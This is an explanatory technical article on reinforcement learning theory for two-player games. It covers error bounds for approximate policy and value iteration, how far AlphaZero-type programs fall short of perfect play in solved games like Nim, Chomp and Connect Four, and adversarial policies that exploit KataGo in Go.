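In the first game, a program on the left path correctly values B at 0 and D at 1. Because C shares D's number, C also seems to be worth 1, so the program switches to the right path. It then correctly values C at 2 and E at 3, which makes B seem to be worth 3, so it switches back. In the third game, the program leaves the best policy as soon as it evaluates it and settles on the worst one, even though its estimates for the positions it visits have no error.

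Geoffrey Gordon first observed such oscillation in 1996, in Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that evaluates the policy it plays. In 2001 he proved that Sarsa's weights stay within a bounded region, but as Young and Sutton note, his proof shows little about how good the policies in that region are. Daniela de Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that approximate value iteration can oscillate too, because there may be no set of weights that its update leaves unchanged.

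A resting point does exist if the move probabilities change smoothly with the estimates. In the first game, the program can rest at a policy of going right half the time, where it estimates that both first moves are worth 1.5. That policy earns 1 on average, half as much as always going right. In Young and Sutton's experiments, two methods with smoothly changing policies settled on mixtures of this kind, while Q-learning kept oscillating. All three methods ended up with the worse policy in the third game.

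Fixing each position's weight in the fit, regardless of the current policy, prevents the oscillation but not the wrong choice. If all four positions in the first game have equal weight, value iteration settles on 4/3 for B and E and 2/3 for C and D, so the program still wrongly goes left.

Young and Sutton also tried small neural networks on versions of the three games in which positions don't explicitly share a number. With four hidden units, the network could represent the values of both paths and learned to go right in all three games, though very slowly in the third. With two hidden units, it kept switching in the first game. In the second, many runs first approached the worse policy, but all of them eventually escaped it. In the third, the network usually settled on the worse policy, but it oscillated in 7 of 30 runs.

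So extra capacity helps, and a network far larger than its task may never show the problem. Young and Sutton suspect that common benchmarks hide the problem for this reason. An Atari game typically occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the networks that learn to play it can take up more than 4,000 kilobytes. The comparison is loose, because the network has to represent the values of positions, not the game's code, and a short set of rules, like that of Go, can produce very complicated values.

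### How much error the bounds allow

The policy improvement proof still works, with some loss at each step, if the program's estimates are never off by more than ε in any position, whatever policy it is evaluating.

1. The program scores each move by its reward plus γ times an estimate. Each score is off by at most γε, so the move it picks is at most 2γε worse than the best one.
2. Playing the new policy for one move and the old one afterwards therefore loses at most 2γε compared with the old policy. Playing the new policy forever loses at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).
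3. Exact policy iteration would multiply the distance from the optimum by at most γ in each round. The approximate version does the same, then adds at most 2γε/(1 − γ).
4. After many rounds, the distance from the optimum is at most

2γε / (1 − γ)².

| γ | Bound for ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.00056 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 0.000005 |

At γ = 0.99, estimates accurate to 0.01 in every position guarantee only that the resulting policy is at most 198 points worse than the best. That bound is useless in a game whose values lie between −1 and 1, where no policy can be more than 2 points worse than the best. To guarantee a policy within 0.1 points of the best, the program would need estimates accurate to five millionths.

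Approximate value iteration has a milder error bound for its value estimates. If each fit comes within δ of the exact sweep in every position, the estimates end up within δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal values. Bertsekas warns that this bound may not mean much, since a program may be unable to keep every fit within δ. In the two-position example, the fit misses the first position's target by 0.8γw. That error grows with w, so no fixed δ bounds it.

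With a table, a program could also check its progress by computing the residual, the largest change that one more sweep would make. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) proves that a bound based on the residual still holds for approximate values with two players. But computing the residual means checking every position, which the paper calls "essentially impossible in practice" for large games.

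### The bounds for two players

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove that in discounted zero-sum games, the exploitability of the final policy is at most

2γε / (1 − γ)² + ε′ / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is again the largest error in the values, and ε′ is the largest error in choosing a strategy for the one-round game at a position. In a turn-taking game ε′ can be zero, because the program only has to pick the largest of a few numbers. Otherwise, even a small ε′ can add a lot to the bound. At γ = 0.99, an ε′ of 0.01 adds 100.

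The first term is the same as with one player, so an opponent doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the theorem covers only approximate value iteration and methods that, like Hoffman and Karp's, evaluate a policy against its best reply. It doesn't cover the more common kind of self-play, which evaluates a policy against itself and can loop even with an exact table. Winnicki and Srikant add that it is unclear whether the theorem applies to least-squares fits, whose errors may not stay below any fixed ε.

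Training on a sample of positions can make the average error small but gives little control over the largest one. Perolat and colleagues therefore also prove a version of their result for average errors. This version multiplies the average error by a factor that compares how often play could reach each position, under any policies, with how often the position appears in the training data. If training never visits a position that play can reach, the factor is infinite. This happened in the stuck stone game, where training never included a pile of six.

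The factor can be enormous even with full coverage. In a game without chance, the two players can together steer to any reachable position with certainty. If the training data are spread evenly over a million positions, play can reach one of them a million times as often as it appears in the data. The theorem averages these ratios over all depths of the game, but in a game like Go they are still far too large for the bound to be useful.

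In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies*, Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016) prove tighter bounds for policies that change over time than for fixed ones.

### Games of fixed length

Board games usually have no discounting (γ = 1), which makes the formulas above divide by zero. But these games have a limited length, so a simpler bound applies. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) proves that in a zero-sum game with a fixed number of rounds, a policy's exploitability is at most the sum of its errors in each round. A round's error is the most the policy can lose in that round, from any position, if the values of all later positions are exact.

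In a turn-taking game, only a player's own moves can lower the minimax value for that player. If every estimate is within ε of the minimax value, each of those moves loses at most 2ε. With ε = 0.01, a player who makes 40 moves loses at most 0.8 points out of a possible 2. If the player makes 100 moves, the bound is the full 2 points, so it guarantees nothing.

This calculation takes the accuracy of the estimates as given. If the program has to learn them by value iteration, errors also build up backwards from the end of the game. Suppose each fit comes within δ of its targets in every position. Then estimates one move from the end are off by at most δ, two moves from the end by at most 2δ, and so on. In a game of 80 moves, 40 for each side, the first player's possible losses add up to 3,200δ. Guaranteeing a total loss below 0.1 would require every fit to be accurate to about 0.00003 in every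 position. The bound grows with the square of the game's length, just as the discounted bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

### What look-ahead recovers

A program can make its targets depend less on its own estimates by playing m moves before using an estimate, which researchers call an m-step rollout. In the two-position example, the targets become 2γᵐw, and each fit multiplies w by 6γᵐ/5. At γ = 0.9, two moves are enough to make w shrink. At γ = 0.99, it takes 19 moves.

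Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for one player and linear formulas. The program looks ahead H moves to choose its policy, then follows that policy for m moves to compute the targets. The errors stay bounded if

γ^(m+H−1) × F < 1,

where F is the most that a fit can multiply the largest error, which is 6/5 in the two-position example. The training positions in each round must also be varied enough to determine all the weights.

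Rollouts alone can therefore prevent divergence, but only look-ahead improves the final bound by much. If the rollouts are very long and the look-ahead is exact, the loss is at most

2γᴴε / [(1 − γᴴ)(1 − γ)],

where ε is now the largest error in fitting a policy's true values. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound depends on H as follows.

| Moves of look-ahead (H) | 1 | 10 | 69 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
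| Bound on the loss | 198 | 18.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.10 |

For values between −1 and 1, the guarantee becomes informative at a look-ahead of about 69 moves. Even with only two moves per position, a complete search to that depth has about 6 × 10²⁰ lines of play. Programs such as AlphaZero instead sample a small part of the tree, and looking further ahead does not reduce the resulting search error in the same way. With a look-ahead of H = 300 moves, a search error of 0.01 would by itself add about 1.05 to the bound.

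Winnicki and colleagues suggest their results may help explain why neural networks and tree search work well together, since a neural network behaves almost like a linear formula under some conditions. They say that making this connection precise needs further work.

### Methods that avoid or soften the problem

Policy-gradient methods that learn only from the results of finished games do not choose moves by comparing estimates, so they avoid the trap in Young and Sutton's third game. The best policy the formula can represent is always a resting point, though these methods can also stop at a worse one. This applies to one player; with two, following the gradient can make their policies cycle, as in matching pennies.

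Oren and colleagues keep the comparison but give less weight to uncertain estimates. Their rule multiplies each move's estimated advantage over the current policy by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is how much true advantages typically vary. If the two are equal, the program acts on half the estimated advantage. The rule improved overall performance in tests that included 9×9 Go and chess. Its derivation assumes that errors are unbiased and independent between positions and moves. A shared formula tends to violate that assumption because one wrong weight affects many estimates.

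### Games with the right structure

Some conditions on the game restore the guarantees. In a linear Markov game, both the rewards and the probability of every next position are weighted sums of a short list of known features. The result of any sweep is a weighted sum of the same features, so the fit is exact and the sweep is still a contraction. Winnicki and Srikant show that in such games, their two-player look-ahead method needs an amount of computation that depends on the number of features instead of the number of positions. If the weighted-sum formula is only approximately right, they prove error bounds that shrink to zero as the formula becomes exact.

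A short list of features cannot describe a board game without chance in this way. Each move leads to one position with probability 1 and to all others with probability 0. Weighted sums can reproduce this exactly only if there are at least as many features as positions that a move can lead to. The stone game would need seven features, counting the empty pile, and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, so the features would save nothing over a table.

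Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, study a training loop modelled on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The program explores positions, improves its estimates for them by search, and fits a formula to the improved estimates. They prove that the loop converges to minimax values and nearly minimax play under three conditions:

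- searching from any position reduces the expected error there by a chosen factor;
- there is a finite set of representative positions such that, if the training data include them and are accurate, the fitted formula is nearly as accurate in every other position;
- exploration reaches such a set within a limited expected time.

The search has to reduce the error by more than the fit can increase it. Shah and colleagues show that all three conditions hold for a program that explores at random, uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and estimates each position's value from the nearest positions in its data. This fit can make the value error up to four times as large, so the search must first cut the error to less than a quarter of its size.

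The proof for this program assumes that similar positions have similar values. Nim violates that assumption, since a single extra stone can turn a loss into a win. Shah and colleagues also prove that when d numbers describe a position, any method needs at least about (1/ε)^(d+2) observed moves in the hardest games to estimate every value to within ε. For ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 moves with three numbers and a trillion with ten. Describing a Go board with one number per point makes d = 361 and requires about 10³⁶³ moves. That is far more than the number of Go positions, so for Go the theorem offers no advantage over a table.

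A neural network may do much better if it learns the structure of a particular game. To use the theorem, someone would still have to prove that the network satisfies the second condition, including in positions it has never seen. Shah and colleagues write that a complete proof of how well deep networks generalize "seems beyond the reach of existing techniques".

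## How AlphaZero-type programs compare with perfect play

AlphaZero's training loop resembles policy iteration, but it approximates every step. In a solved game, researchers can measure the resulting errors by checking each move against an oracle, a solver that gives the exact value of any position.

### AlphaZero's loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use one neural network with two outputs. For each position, it gives a probability p(a) for every move a and an estimate v of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The weights start at random values, and training repeats these steps:

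1. In each position, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead that samples lines of play and spends more effort on those that look promising.
2. It chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one, and does this for both players until the game ends.
3. It labels every position of the game with the final result z and with the search's visit shares π(a).
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights. This moves v towards the result and p towards the visit shares.

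AlphaZero uses its new weights in the next self-play games without first testing them against an earlier version. In AlphaGo Zero, new weights were used only if they won more than 55% of games against the best earlier version.

Each simulation in the search starts from the current position and moves down the tree of positions explored so far. At every position it picks the move with the highest

Q(a) + c p(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

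where Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, n(a) is their number, N is the total for all moves, and c sets how much the search explores. When the simulation reaches a new position, it takes the network's estimate v, or the real result if the game is over, and adds it to the averages along the way.

Suppose an untrained network gives every move in the stone game the same probability and every position a value of 0. With four stones left, taking one wins and taking two loses. If c = 1 and the search breaks ties by taking two, eight simulations visit the winning move six times and the losing move twice. Training therefore moves the network's probability for the winning move from 50% towards 75%, while an exact improvement step would set it to 100%.

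After those simulations, the two averages are +0.5 and −0.5, although the true values are +1 and −1, because the averages still include estimates made before the search reached the end of the game. Plaat notes that alpha-beta search differs by passing back the value of the best reply instead of an average.

In a game that must end, a long enough search removes the error, provided every move has a positive probability. While a move goes unvisited, its exploration term grows with √N, so the search eventually returns to it. A move that is worse than the best by d gets at most about c p(a) √N / d visits, so its share of the total shrinks like 1/√N and the averages approach the minimax values. This can take a very long time. For example, if the leading move has an average of +1, the search counts untried moves as 0, and c = 1, then a move with probability 0.001 is not visited until after about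 a million simulations.

| Step | In the proofs | In AlphaZero | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the policy | compare all moves using exact values | a limited number of simulations | the search overlooks a move that the network rates as unlikely |
| Evaluate the policy | exact value from every position | results of finished games | one result reflects chance and both players' mistakes |
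| Store the answers | a separate table entry for each position | one network for all positions | correcting one estimate changes others |
| Cover the game | every position, without end | positions from the program's own games | errors elsewhere go uncorrected |

AlphaZero's loop is also a form of optimistic policy iteration, and it evaluates the policy against itself. Even with exact steps, this is guaranteed to reach optimal play only in a game that must end.

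*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) describes Athénan, a program that approximates the steps differently. It uses minimax search instead of averages, learns from positions inside the search tree as well as those on the board, and uses positions that the search has solved. Athénan consistently beat a program based on expert iteration, AlphaZero's general approach.

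### When a fixed point is minimax

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's training as converging towards a fixed point of a policy-improvement operator. The operator is the search, which turns the network's policy into a better one. The network learns to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger, so the network's training target keeps changing. At a fixed point, the search no longer changes the policy. Christiano used this description to propose a way of training other AI systems and did not present it as a convergence theorem.

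When every step is exact, any fixed point is minimax. At a fixed point, the table holds the true values of the current policy, and no move in any position looks better than the one the policy plays. The values therefore satisfy the negamax equation, which has only one solution in a game that must end or has discounting. But exact steps don't guarantee reaching a fixed point. In the looping game from the section on two players, for example, the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak rule has a fixed point at 8 but never reaches it.

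AlphaZero's approximate search has other fixed points. In a long search, visits settle so that the moves the search keeps trying have nearly equal scores. If π(a) is a move's share of the N visits, its score is about

Q(a) + c p(a) / (π(a) √N).

At a fixed point, the network already predicts the search, so p(a) equals π(a) and the second term is the same for every move still in use. Those moves must then have equal averages. This requirement does not apply to a move with probability 0, which gets no exploration bonus, so the search may never try it. A policy that never plays the winning move can therefore be a fixed point.

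Such a policy is usually unstable. If the winning move has even a small probability, the search gives it a larger share of visits than the network predicted because its average value is higher, and training then raises its probability. AlphaZero adds noise to the probabilities at the start of each search so that neglected moves still get tried. This works only if the search evaluates the winning move correctly.

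Incomplete coverage can also create a false fixed point. In the stuck stone game, the table wrongly rates seven as a loss, yet looking one move ahead from any pile the program visits changes nothing. Looking two moves ahead from seven would show that the opponent's best result from six, according to the table, is 0 rather than +1. The program would then take one stone and start correcting its values for larger piles.

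Training also fits the network to the search's results only approximately, so the loop can settle at a point where fitting undoes the changes that search makes. This happened with the straight line fitted to the stone game.

A reader commenting on Christiano's post pointed out that AlphaGo Zero stays tied to the real game because somebody eventually wins, even if both players move at random. Without the results of finished games, a program that learned only from its own estimates could rate every position 0, and those ratings would never contradict each other.

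### Nim as an early warning

AlphaZero lost none of its 100 test games against the chess program Stockfish, but this doesn't show how close it came to perfect play, because nobody knows the true value of most chess positions. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, studied Nim, where Bouton's rule gives every right move. They call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the right move in every position. A champion need not be an expert, because it can steer the game towards positions it plays correctly, but the self-play theorems guarantee an expert.

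An AlphaZero-type program was trained on Nim with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 stones, then with six heaps by adding one of 11, and with seven by adding another of 13.

| Heaps | Positions | How often the network told wins from losses | Its choice of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | clearly better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | a smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | nearly random |

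A table for the largest version would take less than a megabyte at one byte per position. The network did no better than a coin toss, even though the program's rating against its own earlier versions kept rising for about 420 rounds of training.

More searching did not always help. With five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven stones from the heap of 9. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The winning move received about one visit in a search of 65,536 simulations and about nine in a search of 4.2 million. In a position with six heaps, where the network gave its wrong choice a lower probability, the winning move received over half the visits by 65,536 simulations and 99.1% by 4.2 million.

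Zhou and Riis then replaced the network with lookup tables, keeping the same search and training. In the five-heap game, the tables were about 80% accurate at choosing moves, roughly twice the network's accuracy. They were about as good as the network at telling wins from losses. The difference in move accuracy shows that function approximation caused much of the network's trouble with moves. The tables were still not perfect after limited training with only 50 search simulations per move.

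In another control, each player could take stones only from their own heaps. The best policy is then to take one stone at a time to avoid running out of moves. The network learned this within ten rounds.

Ordinary Nim is hard for a network to learn because partial knowledge is almost useless. Hiding one heap can make the rest of the position useless for judging who is winning, because Bouton's rule depends on every heap, whereas a partly hidden Go board usually still gives a useful impression of who is ahead. A network that has learned most of the rule may therefore score no better than one that has learned none of it, which gives training little signal for improvement. Zhou and Riis used only one kind of network, an LSTM, which reads its input in sequence. They acknowledge that a design that ignores the order of the heaps might do better.

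Similar gaps appear in less artificial settings. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions. According to Zhou and Riis, a conventional alpha-beta search would find it almost at once. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022), AlphaZero's network won every game without search in the variant it had trained on, but failed in a second variant where minimax search still won.

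### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, checked an AlphaZero-type program move by move in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

Each version of the program was trained three times and played 60 test games against itself for each board. The program was also tested on positions reached by random moves.

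| Game | Perfect games | Moves matching the oracle | Matches in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |

In Chomp, only a move from a winning position can be a mistake, because every move from a lost position loses. On both boards, the first move was wrong in every game. On the 10×11 board, only one of the 110 possible first moves wins. Play became reliable only near the end, when few squares remained.

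The solver used for the Connect Four figure also scores the speed of a win and the delay of a loss. A move that keeps a forced win but takes longer than necessary counts as a mismatch, so the program kept the right result more than 78.5% of the time. It still made serious mistakes, such as opening the published game in the sixth column, which turns a forced win into a forced loss.

The program did much better in the two square-board games that Kong and colleagues show, on 9×9 and 10×10, where it chose correctly on every winning turn. But a square board has an easy winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. Whenever the opponent shortens one, the first player shortens the other by the same amount. The program played this way in both games. On 9×9, the strategy needs only the 81 positions with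 one row and one column. These games show that the training could find a simple plan, but not how the program would play from other positions on the same boards.

### What adding the right answers changed

Kong and colleagues next gave the program extra training labels from the oracle. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded the network for giving high probability to the best moves in positions from its own games. They kept the same network design, search and self-play procedure, and the program still learned its value estimates from finished games.

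| Game | Perfect games with labels | Moves matching the oracle | Matches in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

On 10×11 Chomp, a network of the same size can represent a policy that wins every test game, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why self-play alone got the first move wrong every time.

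The perfect score covers only a small part of the game. The first player never made a mistake, so the second player never had a winning position, and all 793 moves that counted were the first player's. In sampled positions, the program chose wrongly in 6 cases out of 35. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it became a champion without becoming an expert. By contrast, the 9×10 program played 26 imperfect games but made no errors in the sample. That sample is too small to establish perfection, since a program with an 8% error rate would get through 34 random positions without a mistake about one time in 17.

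Play improved least in Connect Four. The first mistake came about four moves later on average, but the longest run of correct moves stayed at about 17. Kong and colleagues suggest that the labels help more in Chomp because correct moves there often simplify the board sharply, while Connect Four offers many plausible moves whose consequences appear much later.

Misleading labels from finished games are one possible cause of the failures, but not a complete explanation. In the ordinary Connect Four test games, the player to move in a lost position went on to win 14.4% of the time because the opponent made a mistake. In training, such a position gets the label +1 when its true value is −1. With oracle labels, however, the rate of such wins rose to 17.4% in Connect Four and from 3.1% to 14.0% in 9×10 Chomp, even though the program chose better moves in both games. Policy iteration also doesn't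 need optimal values at first; it only has to evaluate the current policy correctly before improving it.

A simpler explanation is that the program had too little training. It played 7,000 training games on each Chomp board and 14,000 in Connect Four, while the original AlphaZero played tens of millions. A 10×11 Chomp board has 352,716 positions, counting the empty board. At about 25 moves per game, as in the tests, 7,000 games contain roughly 175,000 positions, including repeats, so even a program that stored a separate value for each position would have seen less than half of them. Oracle labels make each visited position far more informative, so they would help whether the problem was weak search, noisy results or too few games. They also change which positions the program visits, because better moves lead to different games.

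The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, at this amount of training, self-play gave the network a much weaker signal than it had the capacity to learn from. It doesn't show that ordinary AlphaZero would stay imperfect with a thousand times more games. Kong and colleagues call their results a diagnostic case study and leave larger searches and other network designs to later work.

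The one other remedy tested, giving the network the last three boards instead of one, did not help in Chomp, where the match rate fell to 48.3% on 9×10 and 46.3% on 10×11. Riis had proposed it for Nim, where a network given the previous position can learn how to answer the opponent's last change, as Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* illustrates. A Nim move changes one heap, but a Chomp move can remove a whole block of squares, so the difference between two boards offers no such simple clue.

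### Value iteration without tree search

Boige and colleagues removed the tree search from training and used approximate value iteration instead. In each position, their program looks one move ahead, scores each move with the negamax formula, and stores the best score as the target for the network. It then plays a random move with probability 0.3 and the best-scoring move otherwise. After a batch of moves from 128 parallel games, it fits the network to a sample of up to a million stored targets, then continues playing with the new weights.

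The method combines all three parts of the deadly triad, so it could have diverged, but it didn't in any of 20 training runs on Connect Four or 20 on 7×7 Hex. Boige and colleagues also trained AlphaZero on equal amounts of data, with searches of 32 to 512 simulations per move. In both games, the method's value estimates were closer to the oracle's than AlphaZero's were. More simulations made AlphaZero's estimates more accurate, but even with 512 they were less accurate than the method's.

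The difference in targets may explain much of this. AlphaZero learns from the final result of the game, which later mistakes by either player can affect. Value iteration uses the best available score, even when the program then plays a random move, so exploration doesn't directly lower the target. But its targets depend on the network's own estimates, which may be wrong.

Accurate values also led to good moves. The simple program looked only one move ahead, which takes at most 7 network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. Against AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move, it had these average scores, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1:

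| Game | Score for value iteration | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| 7×7 Hex | +0.38 | 0.09 |

Hex has no draws, so a score of 0.38 means winning 69% of the games. In Connect Four, AlphaZero was slightly better. The simple method trained faster. In Connect Four it took about two hours, compared with two days for AlphaZero with 512 simulations, though the training ran on a mixture of machines.

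Boige and colleagues also played both programs against the oracle from fixed openings and counted as errors the games in which a program did worse than the opening's true value. In Hex, value iteration made fewer errors than AlphaZero did at any search size. In Connect Four, value iteration came close to the strongest versions of AlphaZero. When AlphaZero's search used value iteration's values instead of its own, its error rate fell at every search size in both games, so its own value estimates were causing some of its errors.

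The researchers offer a possible reason for the stability. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two moves are equally good, and each estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is too high by 0.05 on average. In a one-player game, each further step back can add another 0.05, for a total of 0.5 after ten steps. In a two-player game, overrating the opponent's next position means underrating one's own, so the average error in this simple model alternates between 0.05 and 0 instead of building up.

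Boige and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis. It covers the bias from taking a maximum, but divergence can have other causes. The two-position example from the previous section diverges even when two players take turns. If the cancellation does help, favorable properties of the network and the training data must also contribute. The 20 runs are good evidence of stability in these games under these settings, but only suggestive for other games or settings.

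Training again stayed stable on Othello and 9×9 Go, in five runs for each game. Looking only one move ahead, the program lost more games than it won against MiniZero, an AlphaZero-type program that used 200 simulations per move. MiniZero still played better when the same search used the program's value estimates instead of MiniZero's own. Neither game has a practical oracle for this kind of test, so the results don't show how far either program is from perfect play. Boige and colleagues did not try chess or full-sized Go.

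### A claimed equilibrium in Go

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program trained without search on the full 19×19 board. Liu and Wang write that QZero "learns a Nash equilibrium policy" through self-play. It uses one network that estimates the value of every move. Like KLENT, it has a bonus for randomness, with a temperature α.

In Liu and Wang's first three attempts, the program learned from its own estimates, and the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. They then trained it on the results of finished games before switching to its own estimates, and all three new attempts started successfully. This fits the comment on Christiano's post about the importance of real results.

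QZero trained for five months on seven graphics processors. Its latest version then played earlier versions, and its record against them improved steadily. QZero also played people on an online Go platform, where it reached the amateur rank of 5 dan using its network alone. Its rating was estimated at about 2,000 to 2,100, compared with 2,200 for AlphaGo's network without search and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

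These are impressive results for so little hardware, but they don't test the claim of an equilibrium. QZero is rated roughly a thousand points below AlphaGo Zero's network, and Liu and Wang say that training was far from convergence. They had planned to lower the temperature gradually as the policy approached an equilibrium, but kept it at 0.081 because the policy hadn't come close enough.

The bound given earlier for KLENT, h τ ln m, would give no useful guarantee at that temperature, even for a fully converged program. QZero's games can last 722 moves, with up to 362 choices per move, so the bound allows a shortfall of about 345 points. The largest possible difference between winning and losing under its scoring is only about 20. The real shortfall could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

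No oracle exists for 19×19 Go, so neither test measures exploitability. A more direct test would be to freeze QZero and train an opponent solely to beat it, but Liu and Wang did not do this. If an opponent won as both Black and White, that would prove QZero's policy was not minimax. Failing to find such an opponent would be weaker evidence that the policy was minimax, because a better opponent might still exist.

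## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple attacks

We can show that a program is far from perfect play even in a game nobody has solved. In Go, White usually gets a few points plus a half for moving second, so games can't end in a draw. One color must therefore have a forced win, although nobody knows which. A minimax player with that color beats every opponent, so it wins at least half its games against anyone if it alternates colors.

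This gives a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a program alternates colors and loses a share L of its games. Even if it loses every game with the color that has no forced win, it must also lose a share of at least 2L − 1 with the other color. Each of those losses costs 2 points, the difference between +1 and −1, so with that color

exploitability ≥ 2(2L − 1).

A program that loses 75% of its games to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 1, and one that loses 97% has an exploitability of at least 1.88, out of a possible 2. If the program loses less than half of its games to that opponent, the bound gives no information.

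### An attacker trained to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. Its training followed AlphaZero's method with two main changes. First, the program played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Second, when it looked ahead, it took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network instead of from its own network. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights.

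The attacker started from random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. It therefore trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then against the newest one, and finally against the newest one with more and more search.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo was using, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points. After training with 0.13% of the compute used for KataGo, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo running without search. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all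 1,000 games against this version.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, but it doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

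KataGo's search is measured in visits per move, which are roughly the simulations described in the previous section. The attacker used only 600 visits. When KataGo used 4,096, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. If KataGo played each color equally often in those games, its exploitability is at least about 1.89. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

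Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later estimated about 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

A stronger all-round Go program would also show that KataGo's strategy isn't minimax, but this attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular mistake that KataGo makes repeatedly.

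### Other programs and human attackers

With no further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It won far too few games to pass the half-the-games test, but these rates are surprising for a player that loses to amateurs. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

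People can use the attack more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and also won after giving it nine handicap stones. A human professional given that advantage would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

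Beating KataGo with ordinary play is much harder. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. People in the Go world had still expected Shin to lose.

Like KataGo, a copy of AlphaZero has lost to a trained attacker. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Timbers and others in which the attacker won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% when the program used 800 visits.

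### Three defenses

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of protecting a Go program. They trained new attackers against each one, because a program that has learned to beat an old attacker may still lose to a slightly different attack.

KataGo's developers had already begun training it on attack positions, the first defense. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, has started from positions with rings. This applies the varied-starts remedy for poor coverage to one kind of position. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94% of games even without search. But after the attacker was trained for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Further attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against later versions won 65% of games against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network.

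They also found a "gift" attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule against repeated boards forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake although it trained with superko and its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids.

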